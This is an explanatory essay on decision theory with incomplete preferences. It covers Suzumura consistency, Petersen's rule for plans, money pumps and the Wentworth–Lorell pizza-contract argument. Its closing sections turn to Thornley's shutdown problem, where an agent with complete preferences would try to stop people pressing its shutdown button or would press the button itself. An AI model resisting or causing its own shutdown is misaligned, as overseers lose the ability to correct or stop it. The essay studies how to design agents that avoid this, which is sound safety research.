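Thornley's policy blocks the known money pumps, but it relies on transitive strict preferences, must be modified to handle options the agent hasn't reached yet, and can rule out every available option after something unexpected happens. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a similar rule for whole plans that avoids these problems and relies on a condition weaker than transitivity. It also proves when the rule keeps an agent safe from exploitation.

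### Suzumura consistency

An agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. That is, if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then Xₙ is not strictly preferred to X₁. The coffee drinker with A ≻ B ~ C ~ A violates this condition. An agent with X ≻ Y ≻ Z and a gap between X and Z satisfies it, although its preferences aren't transitive.

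Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires no more than this, because transitivity can force an agent to compare things it has no basis for comparing. In his example, a teacher knows three students' marks only as ranges:

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

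If two ranges overlap, the teacher treats the students as on a par in that subject. Ann ranks above Bob because she is better at maths and on a par with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may do so but doesn't have to.

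The example isn't entirely convincing, because when each student is better at one subject, that looks more like a gap than a tie. If the teacher left Bob and Carol unranked, the ranking would be transitive. But the weaker condition is useful even to people who accept transitivity, because anything that follows from it also holds for transitive preferences.

Suzumura proved that preferences have a completion exactly when they meet this condition. The condition is necessary because a completion keeps every preference and is transitive. If X₁ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, the completion therefore has X₁ ≽ Xₙ and can't also have Xₙ ≻ X₁.

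With finitely many outcomes, we can also build a completion for any Suzumura-consistent preferences:

1. Add every weak preference that transitivity implies. This can't undo a strict preference X ≻ Y, because that would take a chain of weak preferences from Y to X, and the chain together with X ≻ Y would be a forbidden cycle.
2. If there is still a gap between some X and Y, rank X above Y and add whatever transitivity now implies. Undoing a strict preference V ≻ W would require W ≽ X and Y ≽ V. But then Y ≽ V ≻ W ≽ X, so Y and X were already ranked.
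3. Repeat until no gaps remain.

At step 2 we could just as well have ranked Y above X. Suzumura consistency therefore guarantees that an agent could complete its preferences, usually in many ways, but it gives the agent no reason to do so.

### Strong maximality

The usual choice rule for incomplete preferences is maximality, which permits any option unless the agent strictly prefers another on the menu. Bradley objects that this rule can permit one of two options the agent regards as equally good and forbid the other. If the teacher has one prize to give, maximality rules out giving it to Bob, because Ann is better, but allows giving it to Carol, who ranks equally with Bob.

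Bradley's alternative, strong maximality, works by elimination:

1. Remove every option to which the agent strictly prefers something on the menu.
2. Remove every option that is tied with one already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more goes.

To award the prize, the teacher first rules out Bob, then Carol because she is tied with him, which leaves only Ann. If a fourth student, Dan, were tied with Carol and unranked against the others, the teacher would rule him out in the next round. But if only Ann and Carol were eligible, the teacher could choose either.

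Bradley proves that strong maximality always leaves at least one option on a finite menu if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. If they are inconsistent, a menu can consist of a forbidden cycle. The strict preference then eliminates one option, and each elimination leads to the next around the cycle until no options are left. If the preferences are consistent, they have a completion, and an option ranked top in that completion survives because nothing on the menu is strictly better than it or anything tied with it.

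For an agent with transitive preferences, step 2 changes nothing. If C is tied with B and A is better than B, then A is also better than C, so step 1 has already removed C.

### Petersen's rule for plans

Petersen models the agent's situation as a finite tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance does, and each path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point it might reach. Under the rule, which Petersen calls dynamic strong maximality, the agent may follow a plan only if it passes two tests:

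- The present test: the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- The history test: no other plan that passes the present test was strongly maximal at the start when this one was not.

The history test only narrows the set of plans that the agent already finds acceptable, so it never makes the agent act against a current preference. It keeps the acceptable plans that were strongly maximal at the start, or all the acceptable plans if none were, so it never removes every plan. This helps when the agent loses the album in a fire and has to choose between A- and A--. Thornley's policy bars both, but Petersen's rule selects A-.

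One of Petersen's examples, from the comments under the post, shows the history test at work. The agent chooses A or B+ from one menu, then A+ or B from another, and keeps both items. Suppose the value of each item doesn't depend on the other, so that we can add up the utilities from v₁ and v₂:

| Plan | Total under v₁ | Total under v₂ | Allowed at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A+ | 5 | 1 | Yes |
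| A, then B | 2 | 2 | No |
| B+, then A+ | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B+, then B | 1 | 5 | Yes |

Taking A and then B is worse under both functions than taking B+ and then A+. Suppose the agent starts with A. It has a preferential gap between A+ and B, the two items on the second menu, so both remaining plans pass the test at that point. But at the start, A followed by A+ was acceptable and A followed by B wasn't, so the agent has to take A+. If it had started with B+, it could have taken either A+ or B.

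### What the rule guarantees

Petersen considers both forcing and non-forcing money pumps. The results depend on how the agent makes decisions over time. A myopic agent treats each offer as the last. A naive agent looks ahead, picks a plan and takes the first step without checking whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by backward induction.

| Proposition | Agent and rule | Chance events | Result |
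|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, strong maximality | None | Preferences never force a sure loss |
| 2 | Naive, Petersen's rule | None | Reaches an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start |
| 3 | Naive, Petersen's rule | Probabilities don't depend on later plans | Acceptable plans stay acceptable, and no others become so |
| 4 | Sophisticated, strong maximality | None | Can follow a dominated plan |
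| 5 | Sophisticated, Petersen's rule | None | Reaches an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start |
| 6 | Sophisticated, Petersen's rule | Probabilities may depend on later plans | Same consistency as in Proposition 3 |

Proposition 1 holds even if the agent has no foresight. A series of offers could force a myopic agent from A down to A- only if each offer were strictly better than what the agent held. Those preferences, together with A ≻ A-, would form a cycle.

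The other propositions assume that the agent knows the tree. Proposition 2 holds because removing options never makes an acceptable option unacceptable. A plan that was strongly maximal at the start therefore still passes the present test later, as long as it is available. An agent that has followed the rule always has at least one such plan left, so the history test excludes every plan that wasn't acceptable at the start.

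For Proposition 3, Petersen adds three assumptions about chance. The agent values a plan by the probability-weighted average of its continuations, its preferences between continuations don't change as it moves through the tree, and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent must also have precise beliefs. Its preferences are incomplete because it has several utility functions, so the results don't cover Bewley's agents, whose incompleteness comes from imprecise beliefs.

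The guarantee for chance events applies to whole plans. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the first menu (A or B+) or the second (A+ or B). Planning to take A on heads and B on tails gives an expected utility of 1 under both functions, whereas planning to take B+ on heads and A+ on tails gives 2. But taking A on heads belongs to one acceptable plan and taking B on tails belongs to another, so an agent that made a new plan after the toss could be disposed to take A if it saw heads and B if it saw tails. To avoid this, it must remember which plan it chose as well as which plans were acceptable.

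Proposition 4 is the negative result. In a talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) summarised the problem as a failure of ordinary maximality and backward induction, even for agents whose preferences contain no cycles. Suppose the agent with X ≻ Y ≻ Z and a gap between X and Z can either take Z now or go on to choose between X and Y. It predicts that it would choose X, and since it doesn't prefer X to Z, it may take Z. But it could have had Y, which it prefers to Z. Backward induction discards Y before Y can rule out Z.

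Petersen also allowed the agent to consider separately each way it might resolve a later tie or gap, but this doesn't help here, because the later choice involves neither. The history test helps, as Proposition 5 requires, because X was strongly maximal among all three outcomes and Z wasn't, so the agent continues and takes X. This example can't arise with transitive preferences, because the agent would then prefer X to Z.

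Proposition 6 covers problems in which the agent's plans affect the probabilities. For example, someone might predict what the agent would do if it found money in a transparent box, and use that prediction to decide whether to put money there. A sophisticated agent considers only plans that it expects to carry out, so Petersen's guarantee is limited to the best of those plans.

A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out, even if that later means acting against a preference. An agent that chooses an undominated plan and never leaves it can't end up following a dominated one, so Petersen gives no formal proof for this case.

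Hammond proves that if behaviour in decision trees can be explained as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences, the underlying relations between consequences must be complete and transitive. This is compatible with the results above because his theorem requires the same relations to account for behaviour across the whole range of trees. Petersen's agent treats B and A- differently depending on whether A was once available, so no fixed relation between B and A- accounts for everything it does. Whether Hammond's theorem counts against such an agent depends on whether options that are no longer available may affect a choice, which is also the question at issue in Gustafsson's separability principle.

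According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Petersen's later paper *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom* (forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*) characterises the most permissive preference-based rule of this kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

### Whether repeated choices complete the preferences

An agent could avoid every dominated plan and still, after enough choices, behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling and responds to the worry with Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory and those the agent actually makes. If an agent's preferences permit it to take either the album or the egg, taking the album doesn't make the album mandatory.

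Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. But its preferences allowed either destination when it set off, and would do so again tomorrow.

This argument works only if the agent knew in advance what choices it would face. Petersen proves separate results for surprises in trees without chance events. If the agent discovers more branches but no new outcomes, every outcome that was acceptable at the start and is still available remains acceptable (Proposition 7).

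Suppose the agent gives up the egg for the album and is then unexpectedly offered A-. Petersen extends the history test to the decision tree enlarged by this offer, so the agent compares A- with the egg it gave up and refuses it. The agent now reliably chooses the album over A-, although it has no preference between them.

Surprises also make transitivity more important. The agent with X ≻ Y ≻ Z might choose Z over X and then discover that it can swap Z for Y. It would swap and end up with Y, having turned down X. An agent with transitive preferences would have taken X at the start, so Petersen assumes transitivity for the results about new outcomes.

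Petersen then shows that this effect has a limit. Suppose the outcomes can be divided into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but no two from different classes. Every version of the egg would be in one class and every version of the album in another. Among the best outcomes from each class, no discovery can make it mandatory to choose one over another, so with two classes at least two outcomes remain open.

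This bound applies only when comparability is transitive, so an agent that can compare K with N and N with the egg must also be able to compare K with the egg. The agent in the earlier worked example fails this condition because it prefers lottery N to both K and the egg but has a gap between K and the egg. Similarly, someone who can't rank the egg against the album probably prefers a million dollars to either, which is enough to prevent a division into classes. Petersen also proves that, even without such classes, a choice between unranked outcomes stays open if the agent prefers no other outcome to any of them. This result protects only the outcomes at the top of the agent's ranking.

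### Wentworth's reply

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in the comments that Petersen had defined the problem away. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks one of its acceptable plans at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the completion still happens, but all at once. Wentworth was thinking of AI systems that are supposed to let people shut them down, and for that purpose he cared about what the agent does, not what else it was permitted to do.

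Wentworth's description is accurate within a single tree that the agent foresees. If the agent has chosen a plan that ends with the album, a ranking with the album at the top predicts the rest of its choices. But this is close to the single-choice sense of maximising utility, which is easy to satisfy. As Petersen replied, the same agent might pick A+ over B next time, so the earlier two-menu test could still reveal a gap in its preferences.

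The strength of this reply depends on how much of the agent's life one plan covers. If an agent planned for every possible offer at the start, it would never face a separate decision problem, and a single ranking of whole-life outcomes would fit everything it did. An observer would need fresh copies of the agent to see that it might have chosen differently. An agent that plans one day at a time could reveal gaps in its preferences with each day's new plan.

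Wentworth later distinguished the preferences that go into an agent's decision rule from its revealed preferences, which an observer would infer from its behaviour. He asked whether the revealed preferences would still be incomplete. Petersen answered that we attribute preferences to predict behaviour, and that an observer who inferred a preference for the album from one choice might predict the next choice wrongly.

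Bradley's paper defines revealed gaps by counting an agent as indifferent between two options only if, on every menu that contains both, either both are acceptable or neither is. Economists' usual definition requires only that the agent might choose either when both are available, so it treats every gap as indifference. The egg and the album fail Bradley's test, because adding A+ to the menu rules out the egg but not the album. Bradley notes that the definition works only if the menus include suitable sweetened or soured options.

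An observer would also need to know everything the agent might choose from each menu. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard when observers can't choose the menus.

### Trading A for B and B for A+

Another commenter gave a concrete example of Wentworth's worry. An agent holds A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+.

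| Plan | Result | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | No, because A+ is available |
| Swap once | B | Yes |
| Swap twice | A+ | Yes |

Petersen pointed out that the agent may end up with either B or A+, so neither outcome has become mandatory. The commenter replied that the first swap has become mandatory, since the agent reliably gives up A for B despite having no preference between them.

Both of them are right. The forced swap doesn't reveal a preference for B, because without the second offer the agent could keep A. The agent swaps to reach outcomes that keeping A would rule out. But the commenter had hoped that an agent with preference gaps would leave unranked matters alone, and here it can't. It would even pay 50 cents for the first swap, because it could still end up with the egg and 50 cents, which is better than the egg alone. A different choice rule wouldn't help, because any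 agent that foresees both offers must do the same or follow a dominated plan.

The commenter also considered an agent that uses its starting point to choose between outcomes its preferences don't rank. If it starts with A, it makes both swaps and ends with A+, but if it starts with B, it stays there. It never moves permanently from one kind of outcome to the other, but it will temporarily accept the other kind whenever that leads to a better outcome of the kind it started with.

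Wentworth suggested studying cases where the offers come only with some probability. Suppose that after the first swap there is a probability p that the agent can exchange B for A+, and that otherwise it keeps B. If it plans to accept, the first swap has these expected utilities:

- Under v₁, it is worth 3p, and keeping A is worth 2.
- Under v₂, it is worth p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, and keeping A is worth 0.

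The agent has to make the first swap only if p is at least two thirds. Below that, keeping A has the higher expected value under v₁, so the agent may refuse. If the egg were worth 100 dollars more than the album under v₁, instead of two, p would have to be at least 100/101, or about 99%. The larger this difference in value, the surer the agent must be of the second offer before it has to give up A.

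Wentworth argued elsewhere that small trees leave out many possible trades, and that a larger world would cause fewer such problems for his view. Petersen answered that the theorems don't limit the size of the tree. That is true, but a larger world could also contain more routes from A through B to A+. The theorems guarantee that the agent won't follow a dominated plan, but they don't limit how often it must swap one unranked outcome for another to avoid one.

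### Whether a complete agent would be simpler

In a later online discussion of coherence arguments, a commenter raised a different objection, that anyone who could build a capable agent with incomplete preferences could also build an equally powerful one with complete preferences. The commenter added that the agent with complete preferences would often be simpler, since it wouldn't need a special rule to avoid dominated plans.

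The computation required gives this objection some support. An agent with complete preferences that reasons backwards through a decision tree can keep one best continuation at each point and discard the rest, but an agent with incomplete preferences may have to keep every undominated continuation. With 20 separate choices, each between two unranked items, that could be more than a million plans.

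Another, easier way for the agent to follow Petersen's rule is to give each of its utility functions a positive weight and maximise the weighted sum from then on, which rules out dominated plans. But this agent has completed its preferences, as the objection recommends.

Even so, the objection doesn't support the first premise of the coherence argument. That a simpler agent can avoid dominated plans doesn't show that agents with incomplete preferences will follow such plans. The objection gives a reason to expect complete preferences only if the process that produces AI systems favours simpler agents and nobody wants the behaviour that incomplete preferences make possible. The commenter accepted that Petersen's rule could be promising for someone who did want such behaviour, for example total indifference to being shut down.

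A designer could get some of both by having the agent draw new weights at random for each problem. The agent would be an ordinary maximiser within each problem, though its choices across problems would show preferential gaps. It would never choose an option worth (1, 1) over options worth (3, 0) and (0, 3), since no weighted sum favours it, but that may be a small loss. A bigger difficulty is that the method only works if the problems are separate. If the agent swaps the egg for the album today and unexpectedly gets an offer of A- tomorrow, the new weights might lead it to accept. To avoid this, it would still have to remember that it once had the egg.

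## Whether agents would bargain their way to complete preferences

Rules like Petersen's keep an agent with preferential gaps from following dominated plans. But if the agent could do better by filling its gaps, it would have a reason to change its own preferences, even if nobody was trying to exploit it. John Wentworth first argued that a system can keep its gaps without disadvantage, and later that it would bargain them away.

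### A committee in which every member has a veto

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines an agent that won't trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one. It acts like a committee of two people, one who cares only about mushrooms and one who cares only about pepperoni, and either can veto a swap. No series of swaps can leave the committee worse off, because each member is at least as well off after every swap it accepts. But if both members also like extra cheese, no single utility function over pizzas fits what the committee does. Such a function would have to rate the two plain pizzas equally, and so rate pepperoni with extra cheese above plain mushroom, but the mushroom lover would still veto swapping plain mushroom for pepperoni with extra cheese.

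Wentworth points out that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many outcomes. We place the outcomes in a space with several dimensions, so that the agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first is higher on every dimension. Each member's utility for an outcome is its position on one of these dimensions. The members correspond to the functions in a set of utility functions, except that Wentworth dealt only with definite outcomes and left uncertainty as an open problem.

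Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Traders make a deal only if it leaves none of them worse off, so an outsider can't pump money out of the market as a whole. But the deals they make depend on how wealth is spread among them, so he concluded that the market has no utility function of its own.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objected to this in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). He argued that competent traders would also take guaranteed gains, which the veto committee can pass up. Suppose one deal takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, while another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Each deal is vetoed by the person who would lose from it. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper better off.

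Soares thinks they would find a way to gain even without side payments. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of them is offered a million dollars at a cost of one dollar to the other. If they agree beforehand to accept either deal, each gains almost half a million dollars on average.

### The pizza contract

Soares changed Wentworth's mind. Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argue that a system with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. In their example, John and David must share a pizza, and have these utilities:

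| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. As a committee, they have a gap between anchovy and mushroom, and another between anchovy and pepperoni.

Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, they hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, which John would veto. In the second, they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni, which David would veto. Before they know which situation they will face, they can agree to give up one or both of these vetoes:

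| | First situation | Second situation | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gives up his veto | Mushroom | Anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both do | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only John does | Anchovy | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Only David does | Mushroom | Pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both do better if they both give up their vetoes than if neither does. But each would do better still by keeping his veto while the other gave his up, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and the agreement has to be binding. Otherwise, John will veto the anchovy as soon as he sees that they have mushroom.

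The terms also depend on how likely each situation is. If the second situation is twice as likely as the first, giving up both vetoes raises John's expected utility from 4/3 to 7/3 but leaves David's at 7/3. If the second situation were any more likely than that, giving up both vetoes would lower David's expected utility.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If the second situation is twice as likely as the first, John gives up his veto for certain, and a coin toss when they sign decides whether David gives up his. Without the contract, they get anchovy two times in three. With it, they get anchovy every time in the first situation and half the time in the second, which is still two times in three overall. The rest of the time, they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. This raises David's expected utility from 7/3 to 8/3 and John's from 4/3 to 5/3.

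With these utilities, both would gain if David gave up his veto with any probability between one quarter and one. If the contract keeps the probability of anchovy fixed, the exact utilities don't matter, because it only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni, and both of them rank pepperoni above mushroom.

The post's own version has three offers, each of a randomly chosen pizza. Suppose John and David start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. These are the chances of what they end up with, in sixty-fourths:

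| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gives up his veto | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
| Both do | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| John does, and David does with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 |

The randomised contract raises each person's expected utility by 3/64, or about 0.05. The gain is small partly because they get sausage more than half the time anyway.

### From a contract to a utility function

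Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one outcome (A+) to another (A) and has a gap between a third outcome (B) and each of them. The egg (A), the egg with a dollar (A+) and the album (B) fit this pattern, and so do mushroom (A), pepperoni (A+) and anchovy (B). Whether a gap counts as strong depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the egg and the album were the only outcomes, the gap between them wouldn't be strong, but adding the egg with a dollar would make it strong.

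Their general argument that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can improve its prospects goes like this:

1. With probability r, the agent commits to accepting B in exchange for A. With probability s, it commits to accepting A+ in exchange for B.
2. Raising r makes the agent more likely to end up with B, and raising s makes it less likely. Both effects are continuous.
3. Set r and s to 1. If B is now less likely than it was originally, keep r at 1 and lower s. When s reaches 0, B is more likely than it was originally. By the intermediate value theorem, some s in between leaves the chance of B exactly where it started.
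4. If B is instead more likely when r and s are both 1, keep s at 1 and lower r.

Either way, the chance of B stays the same and some probability moves from A to A+. This works for a committee of any size, because no member ranks A+ below A. But both swaps must have some chance of coming up. Wentworth accepted in the comments that if one never does, the agent gains nothing by completing its preferences.

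A commenter pointed out that a randomised contract can also miss gains, because the pair will sometimes accept anchovy for mushroom and then refuse pepperoni. Wentworth replied that this contract only has to be an improvement, and a better one may exist. An undominated contract can't leave the preferences strongly incomplete, because some other contract would improve on any that did.

The last step is to show that preferences without strong incompleteness come from a utility function. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z. Then it can't have a preference between X and Z, because Y would be unranked against both, which is strong incompleteness. So the outcomes fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group.

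Suppose X ≻ Y, and X′ is in the same group as X. The agent must rank X′ against Y, or else all three would be in one group. It can't prefer Y to X′, because X ≻ Y ≻ X′ would imply X ≻ X′, a preference inside X's group. So it prefers X′ to Y, and by the same reasoning it prefers everything in X's group to everything in Y's. If we number the groups from worst to best, each outcome's group number is its utility.

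This function ranks only definite outcomes, so it doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility when it chooses between lotteries, which is what the coherence argument claims. When a commenter asked about the independence axiom, Wentworth said he hadn't looked into it much.

The earlier convexity argument applies to John and David. Because they can randomise between contracts, a contract maximises some weighted sum of their utilities if no other contract is better for both of them. The coin-toss contract does so with a weight of two thirds on David and one third on John. Under these weights, anchovy and pepperoni are worth 7/3 each and mushroom is worth 4/3. But this works only because John and David were already expected-utility maximisers.

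### A gain that exists only in advance

John and David disagree about whether each swap is an improvement. In the first situation, the contract leaves John with anchovy when he could have had mushroom. In the second, it leaves David with pepperoni when he could have had anchovy. One of them always regrets signing, so both prefer the contract only as a lottery, before they know which situation they are in. In Soares's deal with the peppers, by contrast, the side payment left both people better off for certain.

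A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences faces another case of opaque sweetening. Stochastic dominance requires it to prefer the contract's lottery, while statewise maximality allows it to decline. Since the case for stochastic dominance seemed stronger, the agent should probably prefer the contract if it considers it early enough. If it first considers the contract when it already has a mushroom pizza, it has no reason to sign.

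### Taking the gain without filling the gap

Thornley replied in the comments that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, the veto rule. He proposed another, which he called Caprice after Brian Weatherson's similar rule for agents with several probability functions. Under Caprice, an agent rules out any plan if another available plan is at least as good according to all the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the rest.

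If the agent knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, its situation is the same as the earlier case, where it could trade A for B and then B for A+. A veto rule would leave it with mushroom. The Caprice rule forbids that outcome, so a contract could not shift any probability from mushroom to pepperoni.

The rule also works for the two equally likely situations if the agent compares plans by expected utility at the start. It then rules out only the plan in the first row of the earlier table, which keeps both vetoes. The other three plans are undominated, and the agent can choose differently among them next time. Petersen's rule for plans gives the same result. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that agents with gaps in their preferences play strictly dominated strategies.

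This seems a good answer to the claim that only complete preferences can secure the gain, but it requires the agent to choose a plan beforehand and stick to it. Each of the two situations contains a single swap, so looking ahead after the situation has arisen doesn't help. If the agent chooses to accept both swaps, an observer who assumes it is using the veto rule will infer that it has complete preferences, ranking pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

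Wentworth raised this worry about revealed preferences against Petersen's rule. In the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem* (2023), he said that a rule like Caprice doesn't automatically remove it, though he was "reasonably optimistic" that the problems could be overcome.

### Short-sighted traders who plan ahead

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents are inconsistent in how they consider the future. John and David consider only whether the new pizza is better than the old one when they trade, but they consider all future offers when they sign the contract.

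One of their replies is that the trader and the planner may be different. A designer could choose a short-sighted system's preferences in advance, or evolution or training could shape them. Thornley thinks this changes the conclusion, because the coherence argument was supposed to show that a capable agent would notice its own dominated plans and change. An agent that doesn't know it missed a better pizza has no such reason to change, and a designer who wants gaps in its preferences can leave them there. A commenter answered that this applies to cyclic preferences too. A short-sighted agent with cyclic preferences may be content at every step, and the reason to expect it to change is that some outside process penalises its losses.

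The commenter has a point, but a process that selects for fewer losses might produce foresight instead of complete preferences. Suppose there are two equally likely situations:

- The agent holds A, and can swap it for B and then B for A+.
- The agent holds B, and can swap it for A and then A for B+.

A short-sighted agent with a veto rule makes no swaps and ends up with A or B. If it completes its preferences by committing to prefer B to A, and A+ to B, it gets A+ in the first situation but still keeps B in the second, missing B+. An agent that looks ahead can get A+ in the first situation and B+ in the second without filling any gaps in its preferences.

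Thornley gives a related example in which the commitment doesn't help. The agent starts with neither A nor B and has to pick one. In one of two equally likely situations, picking A means missing A+, and in the other, picking B means missing B+. If the agent picks A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. Thornley concludes that a commitment can reduce this chance only if one situation is more likely than the other.

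Wentworth and Lorell's other reply is to make John and David far-sighted when they trade as well. They would then value each pizza for what they could later exchange it for. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage pizzas for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth a lot, but its value falls as time runs out or if fewer vegetarians turn up than expected. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that the pair commit to a policy that responds to new information, instead of committing to a fixed ranking. A commenter observed that the completed ranking would then keep changing with the agent's beliefs, while the original partial order stayed the same. Such an agent differs considerably from one that settles on a single utility function and protects it.

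### Different beliefs and the cost of a deal

The contract also assumes that John and David agree about the odds. Suppose David thinks the first situation has a 20% chance and John thinks it has an 80% chance. Each then expects to lose more from his own concession than he gains from the other's, and if both give up their vetoes, each expects a net loss of 0.4. Randomising doesn't help, because each man gains only if the other is more than twice as likely as he is to give up his veto, and that can't be true for both.

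Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the argument work, but a simple bet doesn't. Suppose the two people each value a dollar at one unit of utility and bet a dollar on which situation will arise. Each expects to win 60 cents. Adding the contract would cut each person's expected gain to 0.2 units of utility, so they would rather bet and keep their vetoes.

Payments for each swap do work. David could pay John $1.50 whenever John lets anchovy replace mushroom, and John could pay David $1.50 whenever David lets pepperoni replace anchovy. Both end up half a unit better off in either situation, so their beliefs about the odds don't matter. But this requires something they both value and can give each other.

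It also requires them to agree on a price. One commenter doubted that they always could, because contracts can be expensive to make and because of a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, and who can't be sure that a sale would benefit both. Under fairly general conditions, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy guarantees that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more. Each has a reason to misstate what the item is worth to them to get a better price. John could likewise exaggerate how much he dislikes anchovy, and the deal might fall through. The commenter considered contracts that reveal private information only under agreed conditions, but thought these would probably be expensive too.

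Wentworth and Lorell accept that bargaining can break down, but they challenge the view, held by most economists, that real markets don't behave like a single utility maximiser. If that view is right, an entrepreneur should be able to arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. They expect most of the work to be in designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people, and in marketing them. Those costs could easily explain why the contracts are still missing. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth's character similarly says that the pancreas and the thalamus aren't going to start making side deals. Soares grants that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he doesn't expect this of very capable AI systems.

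Another commenter raised the problem of irreversible outcomes. John and David are slowly dying on a desert island, and a boat may come that can rescue only one of them. The commenter expected them to fight rather than agree to a contract. They could in principle agree to draw lots, but whoever lost would have little reason to honour the agreement.

### Whether a single agent is a committee

John and David are separate people who can make offers, refuse them and sign contracts. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no separate parts that can do this. As one critic of the committee model pointed out, its preferences might be incomplete because it lacks information or has limited computing power. If it hasn't yet worked out how it ranks two options, it needs to think harder rather than negotiate with itself.

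Under the multi-utility theorem, a set of utility functions can represent the agent's preferences, but the functions aren't internal parts of the agent, so they can't negotiate. The function that ranks the egg higher, for example, has no money of its own to pay the one that ranks the album higher. Predictions that depend on side payments or bargaining power therefore apply much more readily to markets, companies and groups of AI systems than to a single agent with incomplete preferences.

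The randomised contract doesn't depend on any of this. A single agent that accepts stochastic dominance should prefer the contract's lottery, even if it has no parts to bargain with. It does need a way to commit itself before it knows which situation it will face. It could do this by rewriting its preferences, but adopting a suitable plan would secure the same gain and leave its preferences incomplete.

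Thornley concedes that this doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its gaps. As with the AI system designing its successor, filling a gap only commits the agent to choices it was already willing to make, whereas reversing a preference would lead to choices it now objects to. He calls this a serious limitation for anyone who wants an AI system's preferences to stay incomplete. He suggests training the system to value keeping its preferences as they are, though he wouldn't want to rely on that.

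## Attempts to build AI agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley wants some agents to keep gaps in their preferences because of the shutdown problem, which is how to train AI systems that pursue goals competently but don't try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. In 2024 he proved that, under fairly standard assumptions, an agent will try to keep people from pressing its shutdown button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses it. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. An agent with complete preferences can avoid both only by being exactly indifferent, and any slight improvement to one of the outcomes would then give it a preference. If the agent instead has a gap between the outcomes, it can still lack a preference after the improvement.

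### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, try to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a complete run of the agent, ending in shutdown. The condition has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
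2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

For example, an agent that earns money for its user might prefer earning $5 in one hour to earning $3 in one hour, but have no preference between earning $3 in one hour and earning any amount in two hours.

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. An agent that had no internal ranking of X and Y but always chose X would therefore count as preferring X. This is close to how Wentworth thought about revealed preferences in his dispute with Petersen.

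### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley argues that an agent in the real world rarely chooses between runs of definite length. Almost anything it does leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so it chooses between lotteries over run lengths. This is his reply to the objection that an agent that picks at random between short and long runs would resist shutdown about half the time.

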